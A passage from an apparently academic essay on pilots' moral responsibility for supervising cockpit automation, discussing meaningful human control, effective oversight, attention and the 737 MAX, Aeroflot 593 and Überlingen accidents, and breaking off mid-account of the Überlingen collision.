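Blaming a captain for the injury as well as the poor supervision requires a link between the two. Suppose the phone-reading captain had looked up, seen the steep descent and decided to ignore it, not knowing that a fault had made it impossible to disconnect the autopilot. He would be to blame for not trying, but it would be odd to blame him for the descent, which would have continued whatever he did. In real accidents the link is usually a matter of probability. A captain who misses an error through inattention is heavily to blame for the harm if attentive captains would catch that error nine times in ten. If they would catch it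 only one time in ten, his inattention is just as bad but probably made no difference.

The no-control argument is therefore right about outcomes that no reasonable supervision would have prevented. The number of such outcomes depends on how engineers and airlines have designed the system and the pilot's job.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep control over the use of force but not on what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven saw that having a person present was not enough, since the person might only press a button when a light goes on. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to cover a person and a machine together, and meant the result to apply outside warfare too.

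Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers usually think of control as a causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking instead concerns whether the machine's behaviour would change if the reasons changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow this test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. An autopilot that holds 3,000 feet because the crew selected it can fail in a similar way. It does what the captain wants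 as long as the ground is well below, but it would hold that altitude even if a hill were in the way.

A system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers or legislators, not only those of the pilot. When an A320's computers prevent a pilot from pulling the nose up into a stall, they override the pilot's input but respond to the engineers' reason for the limit, which the pilot presumably shares. An aircraft can therefore be under meaningful human control when its pilot has little control of it.

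The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. An airline could have the same gap if its software supplier knew about a weakness in the descent calculation and its captains knew only that they were in command.

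Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss pilots who use a collision avoidance system, which coordinates an escape manoeuvre with a nearby aircraft. The normal policy in a split-second emergency is to defer to the system. Following earlier work by van den Hoven, they argue that pilots have a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who neglects this check, and whom the system later prevents from acting as they should, may be responsible for the collision. But no pilot can inspect everything, so pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these people failed, they may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible without undue difficulty.

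One objection to the account, reported in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, is that tracking can do little to show who is responsible, because a fact that is a reason for one person is equally a reason for another. A hill ahead is a reason to climb for the captain, the first officer and the engineer alike, so a system's response to the hill does not show who controls it. Assigning responsibility then depends mostly on tracing.

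Kozlovski raises the different problem that reasons do not always favour a single option. Suppose a passenger is seriously ill, and the crew can divert to a near airport with a small hospital or to a farther one with a large hospital. Either choice may be reasonable. A system that presents one of them as the answer settles a question that the reasons left open. It has made no error about the reasons, but it is hard to say whose decision that was.

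### Four conditions for effective oversight

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions apply to the whole system and do not say what a particular supervisor needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask this about anyone who oversees a high-risk AI-based system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person can do it effectively if and only if they have:

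- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what they could do about it
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly

All four come in degrees, and how much a supervisor needs depends on the job. A person lacks causal power if they can only watch, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An unattractive option still counts as real, so a captain who dislikes going around because it uses fuel and time has causal power. A captain whose only chance to override lasts a fraction of a second may not. People also seem to notice when they lack a choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing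 drones in which participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

Self-control matters especially in a cockpit. Sterz and colleagues say that if overseeing a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot help daydreaming, the oversight will fail. Their remedy includes designing a better job, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy. A captain whose mind drifts in the fourth hour of an uneventful cruise may therefore have an excuse that a captain distracted by his phone lacks, because the second captain could have put the phone away.

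Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a pilot who sincerely wants to do the job well but cannot supervise effectively is not morally responsible for the risk. An airline that put a conscientious pilot in an impossible position therefore could not truthfully say that someone responsible was supervising the aircraft.

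The equation needs some repair, though, because taken literally it requires the supervisor to have sufficient knowledge. The captain on his phone did not know that the descent was too steep, so he would not be responsible for it, and the less attentive he was, the stronger his excuse would be. The natural solution is to count what he should have known, as the knowledge condition does, or to trace his ignorance back to his choice to pick up the phone.

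### Whether automation has taken too much

W. D. Holford argues in the Journal of Business Ethics that pilots now largely lack control. The law gives them ultimate responsibility, but on his reading of human-factors research, automation has taken away their actual authority over decisions and their ability to respond well to the unexpected. This makes them moral crumple zones, Madeleine Elish's term for operators who absorb the blame for systems they had little control over.

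Holford's idea of control is more physical than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. He draws on a philosophical tradition in which skilled people often respond to a situation directly, without first building a model of it. Pilots develop this ability by gradually mastering an aircraft. Holford thinks that algorithmic systems present the situation through fixed categories, which hide parts of it or limit the pilot's natural response. He considers spreading responsibility across pilots and technology, but warns that this could further erode pilots' skills and that the technology adapts poorly to the unexpected. He prefers to redesign the cockpit and the way people work in it so that pilots regain full meaningful control.

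The obvious objection is that airline flying became much safer during the decades when automation spread. Better engines, radar, weather forecasts and training also contributed, but some of the improvement surely came from systems that hold a precise path or warn of high ground. Returning work to pilots might bring back accidents that those systems now prevent, and passengers have a stronger claim to a safe flight than pilots have to a satisfying kind of control.

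The safety record is weaker evidence against Holford's diagnosis, because automation could prevent many ordinary accidents and also leave pilots less able to cope with the rare emergencies it cannot handle. Accident rates would still fall if the first effect were larger. In that case it might be right to keep the automation, but wrong to expect the crew to perform in an emergency as if they had been flying by hand. The record also does not show that every part of the present design is needed. More hand-flying practice, for example, would restore some skill without removing any warning system.

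### Measuring the pilot's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to put a number on how much a person contributes. Their formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A result that could equally well go either of two ways has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. The formula is:

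Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out, and Y is everything the automation sensed, inferred and selected. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the person. A score of 0 means the automation fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of the automation.

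Suppose a system recommends either diverting or continuing, and the pilot decides. To keep the arithmetic simple, let it recommend diverting on half of all flights, and let the pilot reject one recommendation in ten of each kind. The aircraft still diverts half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the pilot's decision nine times in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. The pilot scores 0.47. Other pilots would score as follows:

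| What the pilot does | Score |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 |
| Rejects one in a thousand | 0.01 |
| Rejects one in ten | 0.47 |
| Ignores the system and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Rejects every recommendation | 0 |

A pilot who accepts every recommendation scores zero. But one such pilot might analyse the weather himself each time and find that the system was right, while another might never look. Both score zero, although only the first would have rejected a bad recommendation. If the system is wrong once in a thousand flights and the careful pilot catches every error, he has supervised perfectly, but his score rises to only 0.01, nearly the same as the negligent pilot's. A pilot who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, even though he deserves the most criticism.

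The score therefore measures contribution, and a pilot who contributes little may have supervised excellently or terribly. Douer and Meyer present it as a measure of causal responsibility, which they distinguish from role and moral responsibility. They hope it will protect people from unjustified liability and self-blame. It could help as a warning, because a very low score should prompt someone to ask why. Having no independent information with which to test the recommendations is a reason not to blame the pilot, but if he had that information and ignored it, his small contribution is part of what he did wrong.

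Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system in which a person and a machine each observe a different property of an object, and the person decides whether to attack. The person's score fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good, even though the person always made the final decision. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading.

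The conclusion is sensible, but the percentages come from a model in which the person is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. The model also leaves out time, so it cannot represent a captain who has two seconds to act. A follow-up, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), offered a proof of concept and left more complex automation to later work.

### Feeling in control

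Automation also changes how much control people feel they have. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* with 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA who had no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. The participants watched an aircraft follow its route on a screen until another aircraft appeared in its path. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third, it also set the heading, and participants only pressed the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything.

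After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to perceive the gap between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, which psychologists call intentional binding, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of having caused the effect. Each participant did nine trials at each level, then rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

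The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step up in automation. The two measures had an average correlation of −0.84 within individuals. At the shortest delay, however, the level of automation did not significantly affect the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding may occur only within a range of delays that depends on the task.

The ratings are not very surprising, since people who did less said they had caused less. More interestingly, participants pressed the same button at three of the four levels, yet felt less responsible for the effect when the computer had chosen the heading. The comparison with full automation is less direct, because participants pressed nothing at that level and judged the delay from a light and a sound. The experiment had 13 participants, none of them professional pilots, so it cannot show how strongly an experienced captain would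 react.

Feeling in control is different from being in control. A captain may feel in charge while holding a disconnected lever, or feel like a spectator while a switch that would prevent an accident is within reach. The second captain can still act, so the feeling alone does not excuse him, but it may make him slower to act. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports that researchers have proposed the loss of a feeling of control as one cause of people's poor performance when they have to take over from failed automation. Berberian and colleagues did not test whether people who felt more in control also flew better, and left that question for later research.

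## Knowledge and attention in active supervision

To have guidance control over leaving the autopilot engaged, a captain has to know what the aircraft should be doing, notice when it does something else, and have time to respond. A pilot can face the instruments for hours without meeting any of these conditions.

### Active and passive supervision

A pilot supervises passively by looking at the displays and waiting for something to seem wrong. Active supervision means forming an independent expectation, comparing the system's behaviour with it and acting on a mismatch. This working definition doesn't come from a regulator or a textbook. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, observed that pilots receive little procedural guidance on how to monitor automation actively.

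Active supervision has five requirements:

- a model of the system: knowing which functions are running, what each one controls and roughly how it behaves
- an expectation: knowing what the aircraft should do next, from reasoning that does not depend entirely on the system
- a comparison: looking at the right instrument at the right time
- a threshold for acting: knowing how large a mismatch, or how strong a doubt, calls for intervention
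- time to act: having long enough to notice the problem, understand it and correct it

The pilot who worked out that a descent needed 2,300 feet a minute, and then saw 1,800 on the dial, was comparing the reading with an expectation. That expectation has to be at least partly independent of the computer. A captain who takes the descent path from the computer and checks that the aircraft follows it will catch an autopilot that strays from the path, but not an error in the path itself.

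The threshold for intervening is a compromise, because a pilot who intervenes at every small deviation adds work and may make things worse, while one who waits for certainty may run out of time. In the American test standard that Casner and Schooler used, a pilot should cross a point within 300 feet of the assigned altitude and 10 knots of the assigned speed. The threshold can be much lower when the pilot doubts the automation itself. The Airbus A310 manual instructed pilots to disconnect the autopilot immediately if they merely suspected that the aircraft was not behaving normally under it.

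### When ignorance excuses

Active supervision depends on two kinds of knowledge. Pilots learn how the aircraft works mostly from manuals and training, so they rely on what other people have chosen to tell them. They learn what it is currently doing mostly from the instruments, so they rely on their own attention.

A pilot may not know how an automated system works, or may not know what it has just done. Either kind of ignorance is culpable if it results from neglecting something the pilot could and should have done, and is otherwise blameless. The same pilot can be blameless for the first kind and culpable for the second.

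### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, explains how MCAS worked. It operated only when the crew was flying by hand with the flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

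On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. His speed and altitude readings differed from those of the first officer, who asked the air traffic controller to confirm the altitude and later the speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again.

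The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating, but they had no way of knowing that this was why the problem had eased. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, which they countered only in part. All 189 people on board died.

Boeing had not told crews about MCAS. In The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019), Indonesian investigators say that the lack of guidance in flight manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond properly. The pilots were flying by hand and did not know there was an automatic function to supervise. They therefore had no model of the system and could not have formed one in the time they had, however closely they paid attention.

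Boeing also expected pilots to react very fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the Indonesian report criticised an assumption that crews would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took about eight seconds to respond, as did another crew who had the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) gives the assumed time as four seconds. It found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

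The NTSB attributes the gap to how Boeing tested pilots' reactions. In its simulator trials, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore had no shaking control column and no warnings of conflicting speeds and altitudes. The real crews had all these alerts at once, each suggesting a different problem.

The crew who flew the aircraft the evening before landed safely, which makes the case harder. They noticed that the aircraft was repeatedly trimming itself nose-down, and the captain switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. He switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS could therefore survive the fault by treating it as a runaway stabiliser, for which crews already had a procedure.

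Their success shows that a solution was available, but not that every competent crew would have found it in time. Even they acted only after several nose-down movements. The accident crew were not to blame for not knowing about MCAS. They are more open to criticism for failing to recognise a runaway stabiliser, but runaway trim would normally be continuous, whereas this movement stopped and restarted between the pilots' own inputs, amid several other warnings.

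The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 knew much more about the fault. In November 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed crews to switch off the tail motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, the Ethiopian crew met the same fault just after take-off, discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people on board died. The crew mainly lacked time and a manageable way to recover. The NTSB drew its account of both accidents from preliminary reports.

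### Aeroflot Flight 593

On 22 March 1994, an Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong crashed in Siberia with 75 people on board. The pilot in command, Andrei Danilov, was resting in the cabin. A relief captain, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, was in the left seat, and the co-pilot, Igor Piskarev, was in the right. Kudrinsky's two children and another airline captain, travelling as a passenger, were visiting the cockpit. The Russian Ministry of Transport's *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS* (1994) describes the events almost second by second.

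| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:43 | Kudrinsky gives his seat to his daughter Yana, 13, and later shows her a turn by adjusting the autopilot |
| 17:51 | His son Eldar, 15, takes the seat |
| 17:54:25 | Eldar asks whether he can turn the control wheel, and his father says yes |
| 17:54:44 | Kudrinsky begins the same demonstration turn |
| 17:55:12 | Yana starts talking to her father, who stops watching the flight |
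| 17:55:25 | Eldar and Piskarev are both holding their control wheels, and the combined force begins to disconnect the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft |
| 17:55:36 | The aircraft has banked to 20 degrees, and Eldar asks why it is turning |
| 17:55:45 | The visiting captain suggests that it is entering a holding pattern, and Piskarev agrees |
| 17:55:49 | The bank reaches 45 degrees, the operating limit |
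| 17:55:54 | Piskarev begins to correct the bank, now at 63 degrees |
| 17:58:01 | After a stall, a dive and a spin, the aircraft hits the ground |

The autopilot stopped controlling the roll but kept holding the altitude, and the displays still showed the mode that the crew had selected. The Russian investigators, who reproduced the flight with Airbus in a simulator and in the air, found that the aircraft had neither a light nor a sound to signal this partial disconnection. Accounts of the accident nevertheless often mention a warning light that the pilots missed. For example, *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a British government article from 2019, describes a silent indicator light.

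If a light had warned the crew of the disconnection, they might have been at fault for missing it. Without one, they could have detected it only by a change in the force on the wheel, which Piskarev could easily have attributed to the boy. Training hadn't covered this feature of the autopilot, and the manual overstated the force needed to trigger it. The pilots were therefore largely blameless for not knowing about the disconnection itself.

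Their ignorance of the bank was harder to excuse. The attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's bank and pitch, is one of the main instruments, and Russian rules required one pilot to monitor it continuously. Kudrinsky probably could not see it well because he was standing behind his son. But he had chosen to leave his seat and let an untrained person sit in it and touch the controls. His ignorance resulted from those choices, so it does not excuse him.

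Tracing does not require him to have foreseen the exact mechanism, so it can apply even if he had no way of foreseeing a silent disconnection from the ailerons. Airlines keep a qualified pilot at each set of controls because unexpected things happen, and anyone in his position would have known that he was giving up this protection. If the same disconnection had surprised two pilots in their seats watching the horizon, they would not have known the cause either, but they would probably have levelled the wings.

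Piskarev shares some of the blame. He had not arranged the visit, but he was the only qualified pilot at the controls, and he accepted the explanation of a holding pattern as the bank passed 45 degrees. His seat was so far back that he could not fly properly. Danilov formally commanded the flight but was on a planned rest, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests he knew about the demonstration or had reason to expect it.

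### Confusion, surprise and being out of the loop

A mode is a setting that determines what the automation does, such as holding an altitude or following a route. Mode confusion occurs when the crew believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another. On Flight 593, the displays contributed to the confusion by indicating that the autopilot was still following the route.

An automation surprise occurs when the aircraft does something that the crew did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The British article, citing an American pilots' association, reports that "what is it doing now?" is among the most common phrases on a modern flight deck, but it gives no figures. Mode confusion often leads to a surprise, though it may go unnoticed as long as the aircraft does what the crew expects. The Lion Air pilots were surprised repeatedly without mode confusion, because they could not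 be mistaken about the mode of a function they had never heard of.

Surprise shows that the pilot had an expectation about what the automation would do. A pilot who is never surprised by the automation either understands it very well or has stopped predicting what it will do. But trying to explain a surprise can take up too much of the pilot's attention. The three pilots on Flight 593 were trying to work out why the aircraft had turned when they needed to look at how steeply it was banking. The NTSB compared the 737 MAX crews' difficulty in sorting through many alerts with that of the crew of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009.

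The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who take over a system after monitoring it do worse than people who were already controlling it. They understand the situation less well and may have lost some skill. The Russian investigators cited research in which pilots needed at least three seconds to readjust after a brief distraction from the instruments, and 10 or 11 seconds after a long one. Kudrinsky was distracted for 24 seconds. Piskarev began to correct the bank six seconds after it reached the limit and two seconds after the aircraft started to shake. The investigators considered this an average reaction, but he had too much to catch up on.

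### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that such problems are a predictable result of how engineers automate. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from flight decks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the system and take over when it fails.
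2. Taking over requires practised skill, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
3. Operators lose skill and knowledge when they do not use them, and the picture takes time to build.
4. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens.
5. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that each one is correct.
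6. Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only someone already in control of the process could do well.

To support the claim about building a picture, Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who has to take over in three seconds has no time to do this. Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. The A310's autopilot did this when it raised the nose to hold altitude in a steepening bank, until it could no longer do so and the wing was close to stalling.

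The premise about attention comes from vigilance experiments and applies imperfectly to a cockpit. Pilots talk to controllers, check fuel and have a colleague beside them, so they rarely spend half an hour staring at one dial. Aircraft also have alarms, which Bainbridge thought essential for rare faults, though she asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working.

Pilots can roughly check a computer's output, so the premise about checking decisions is too strong if it means that they can't test it at all. A pilot can't reproduce the flight management system's descent calculation, but can use the rule of three miles per thousand feet to see whether the answer is close. Bainbridge allowed for this when she said that operators could judge only whether a decision was acceptable. Because a rough check misses subtle errors, it is fair to expect pilots to catch only gross ones.

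*The ironies of human factors* (2025) responds to Bainbridge by criticising her field's tendency to treat variation in human performance as a liability. It argues that this variation is an asset, and that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. The Lion Air captain who diagnosed the fault by switching the tail motor off, on and off again is a good example. But people also adapt in bad ways, and a designer cannot assume that the next crew will be as resourceful.

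### What pilots think about

If Bainbridge is right, a pilot's mind will wander when the automation is working well. To find out what pilots think about, Casner and Schooler put 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The nine captains and nine first officers had an average of about 11,000 flying hours. Each flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport beside a pilot working with the researchers, and had to cross two points at assigned altitudes, one of them also at an assigned speed.

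The pilots chose how much automation to use. At the higher level, the computer decided when to descend and how to meet the restrictions. At the lower level, the pilots made these decisions and entered each altitude and speed, while the computer still steered the aircraft along the route. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They answered 1 for the task at hand, 2 for other thoughts about the flight, such as planning ahead, and 3 for anything else, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, giving 144 answers in total.

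| Situation | Answers | Task at hand | Other flight matters | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing a restriction | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting a restriction | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating it | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots planned more when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped, but they did not daydream more. They thought about unrelated things three times as often when they were on course to meet a restriction as when they were going to miss it, and hardly ever while operating the automation.

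Casner and Schooler thought this showed some discipline, since the pilots' minds wandered when the flight needed less of their attention. This is reassuring about difficulties that a pilot can foresee, but not about hidden faults. A descent with a false path on the display seems to be going well until it fails, so it is the kind of flight on which attention drifts.

The study recorded only 24 answers at the lower level of automation and only two unrelated thoughts among pilots who were missing a restriction. The pilots also chose their own level of automation, so the comparison between levels cannot establish cause. The study did not measure whether daydreaming pilots noticed less. On the other hand, the pilots knew that researchers were evaluating them during a short and busy arrival, and Casner and Schooler expected more unrelated thought on long, quiet flights.

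A companion study tested the skills of 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, according to AIN's *Prolonged Use of Automation Dulls Pilots’ Edge* (2014). Casner (2014) and his colleagues found that the pilots could still scan instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who did worse at these tasks also tended to report more unrelated thoughts when using automation.

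This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected physical skills to deteriorate with disuse, but it supports her concern about knowledge and judgement, the skills that active supervision needs most. The study can't show whether wandering thoughts weaken these skills or whether pilots with weaker skills find it harder to stay engaged.

### Whether a lapse of attention is a fault

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If people cannot sustain attention to a reliable system, it seems that pilots have no duty to do so and that a lapse in attention is never a fault.

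Some lapses of attention are inevitable over a whole flight, but it doesn't follow that a particular lapse was inevitable or should be excused. Nobody can concentrate on an altimeter for four hours, but a captain can usually look at it when the aircraft is about to level off.

Some lapses are still excusable under this argument, such as when a captain has made every check on time and her mind drifts for 20 seconds in a quiet cruise. People often don't notice that their minds are wandering, so she could not simply have decided to stop. The court in *Brouse* imposed a duty to keep a "constant" lookout, which is reasonable only if "constant" means looking often enough and at the right times.

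A duty of active supervision avoids much of this difficulty because it consists of tasks a pilot can do. Before a descent, the pilot can estimate the descent rate and decide when to check it against the instruments. Before changing a mode, the pilot can predict what the aircraft will do next. A pilot who skips these steps has neglected a feasible task, whether or not constant attention is possible.

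Airlines select and train pilots to do better than ordinary people, and training can extend what a pilot is able to do, so an excuse that works for a passenger may not work for a captain. But training has limits, and the minds of the highly experienced pilots in Casner and Schooler's study still wandered. Professional skill consists more in using habits that make up for ordinary powers of concentration than in having unusual ones. In an earlier study by Casner, even a perfunctory conversation about where the aircraft was and where it was going was enough to reverse the loss of awareness that came with advanced navigation equipment, so a crew that never has such a conversation is missing an easy precaution.

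Another reply is that if pilots cannot do the job as designed, someone ought to redesign it. Bainbridge recommended that automation should fail obviously, and that alarms should cover any rare event the operator has to notice quickly. The Russian investigators also asked for measures to stop the A310's autopilot from giving up roll control without a warning. Casner and Schooler suggested written procedures for active monitoring, and systems that occasionally give the pilot a task when all is going well. They warned that merely making the automation more reliable might lead pilots to daydream more.

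Some added tasks do not help. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking a pilot to predict the altitude at the next waypoint would probably work better than asking for the present altitude, because the pilot could not copy the answer. Better design would also leave pilots with fewer excuses. A captain who ignores a clear alarm has less of an excuse than one who had no alarm, although the aircraft with the alarm is safer.

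Being unable to do a task can also create a duty to say so. A driver who is falling asleep may be unable to stay alert, but she can pull over. Similarly, a pilot who is too tired to monitor the automation, or who no longer understands what it is doing, can tell the other pilot, hand over control or return to a simpler mode. A pilot who says nothing lets others rely on supervision that isn't taking place.

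A pilot's duty to disclose her limits applies only to those that she knows about and others do not. A captain who has slept badly should tell someone, but she does not need to report that human attention is limited, because airlines, manufacturers and regulators have known that for decades. It would also be unfair to rely on pilots' honesty while punishing those who admit to being tired or confused.

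Declaring a limit can take only a few words. When Kudrinsky left his seat, he did not formally hand over control to Piskarev, the co-pilot. Had he done so, Piskarev would have known that he alone was now watching the aircraft, and would have had a reason to pull his seat forward.

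## Information, recommendations, instructions and automatic action

A pilot's responsibility also depends on how much a system leaves the pilot to decide. Suppose an airliner is flying level towards a hill that rises above its altitude. A map display could colour the hill red. A planning system could propose a climb to 6,000 feet. A loud voice could order the crew to pull up. Or the autopilot could start climbing by itself and continue unless a pilot disconnected it.

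The hill shown in red is information. The proposed climb is a recommendation, which the crew can accept or reject. The order to pull up is an instruction, which the crew must follow unless that would be unsafe. The climb that starts by itself is an automatic action.

| Output | What the crew still has to do | What the pilot answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Work out what it means, find the options, choose one and carry it out | Noticing the information and using it sensibly |
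| Recommendation | Decide whether to adopt it | The decision to accept or reject it, as far as the crew could test it |
| Instruction | Carry it out, unless that would be unsafe | Complying promptly and correctly, and recognising an exception |
| Automatic action | Let it continue or stop it | Letting it continue, if there was time and reason to stop it, or stopping it without good reason |

A pilot who does nothing turns down a recommendation and disobeys an instruction, but allows an automatic action to go ahead. Inattention therefore creates a different danger in each case. If the planning system recommends a climb to avoid a hill and nobody looks at the screen, the aircraft hits the hill. An autopilot that climbs automatically clears the hill even when nobody is looking, but it might climb into another aircraft's path.

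The outputs also differ in when a pilot needs a reason for what she does. A captain who accepts a recommendation may have to explain why she thought it was sound. If she obeys an instruction, she can normally cite the rule that required her to obey. She needs a further reason only when she disobeys.

The same words on the screen can be a recommendation or an instruction, depending on the airline's rules. "Divert to Cologne" is a recommendation if the airline leaves the choice to the captain, and an instruction if its manual requires captains to comply.

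### How TCAS prevents collisions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence when air traffic control has failed to keep them apart, produces both information and instructions. It sends radio signals that trigger replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses a series of replies to calculate how fast the two aircraft are closing, then divides the distance by that speed to estimate the time until a possible collision. For two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or 12 nautical miles a minute, the estimate is 40 seconds.

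At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory about 48 seconds before the closest approach. This is information. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to respond, but they should not manoeuvre because of the advisory alone. If the conflict continues, a resolution advisory follows about 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is an instruction, usually to climb or descend, and a display shows how fast. The pilot flying should start the manoeuvre within about five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that if one crew has to climb, the other has to descend.

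This coordination is the main reason for making the resolution advisory an instruction. Each manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew does its part. A captain who looks out of the window and decides that descending would be better may have judged the geometry well, but the other crew is already descending. Pilots may refuse an advisory if following it would endanger their own aircraft, for example by making it stall or fly into the ground, but not merely because they prefer another manoeuvre.

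On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre. The same advisory then triggers an automatic action, and the crew's task changes from flying the manoeuvre to checking that the aircraft responds correctly.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL Boeing freighter were flying crossing routes at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two positions alone while his colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his conflict-warning system.

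Both crews received a traffic advisory 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, as the Tupolev crew was starting to descend, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend.

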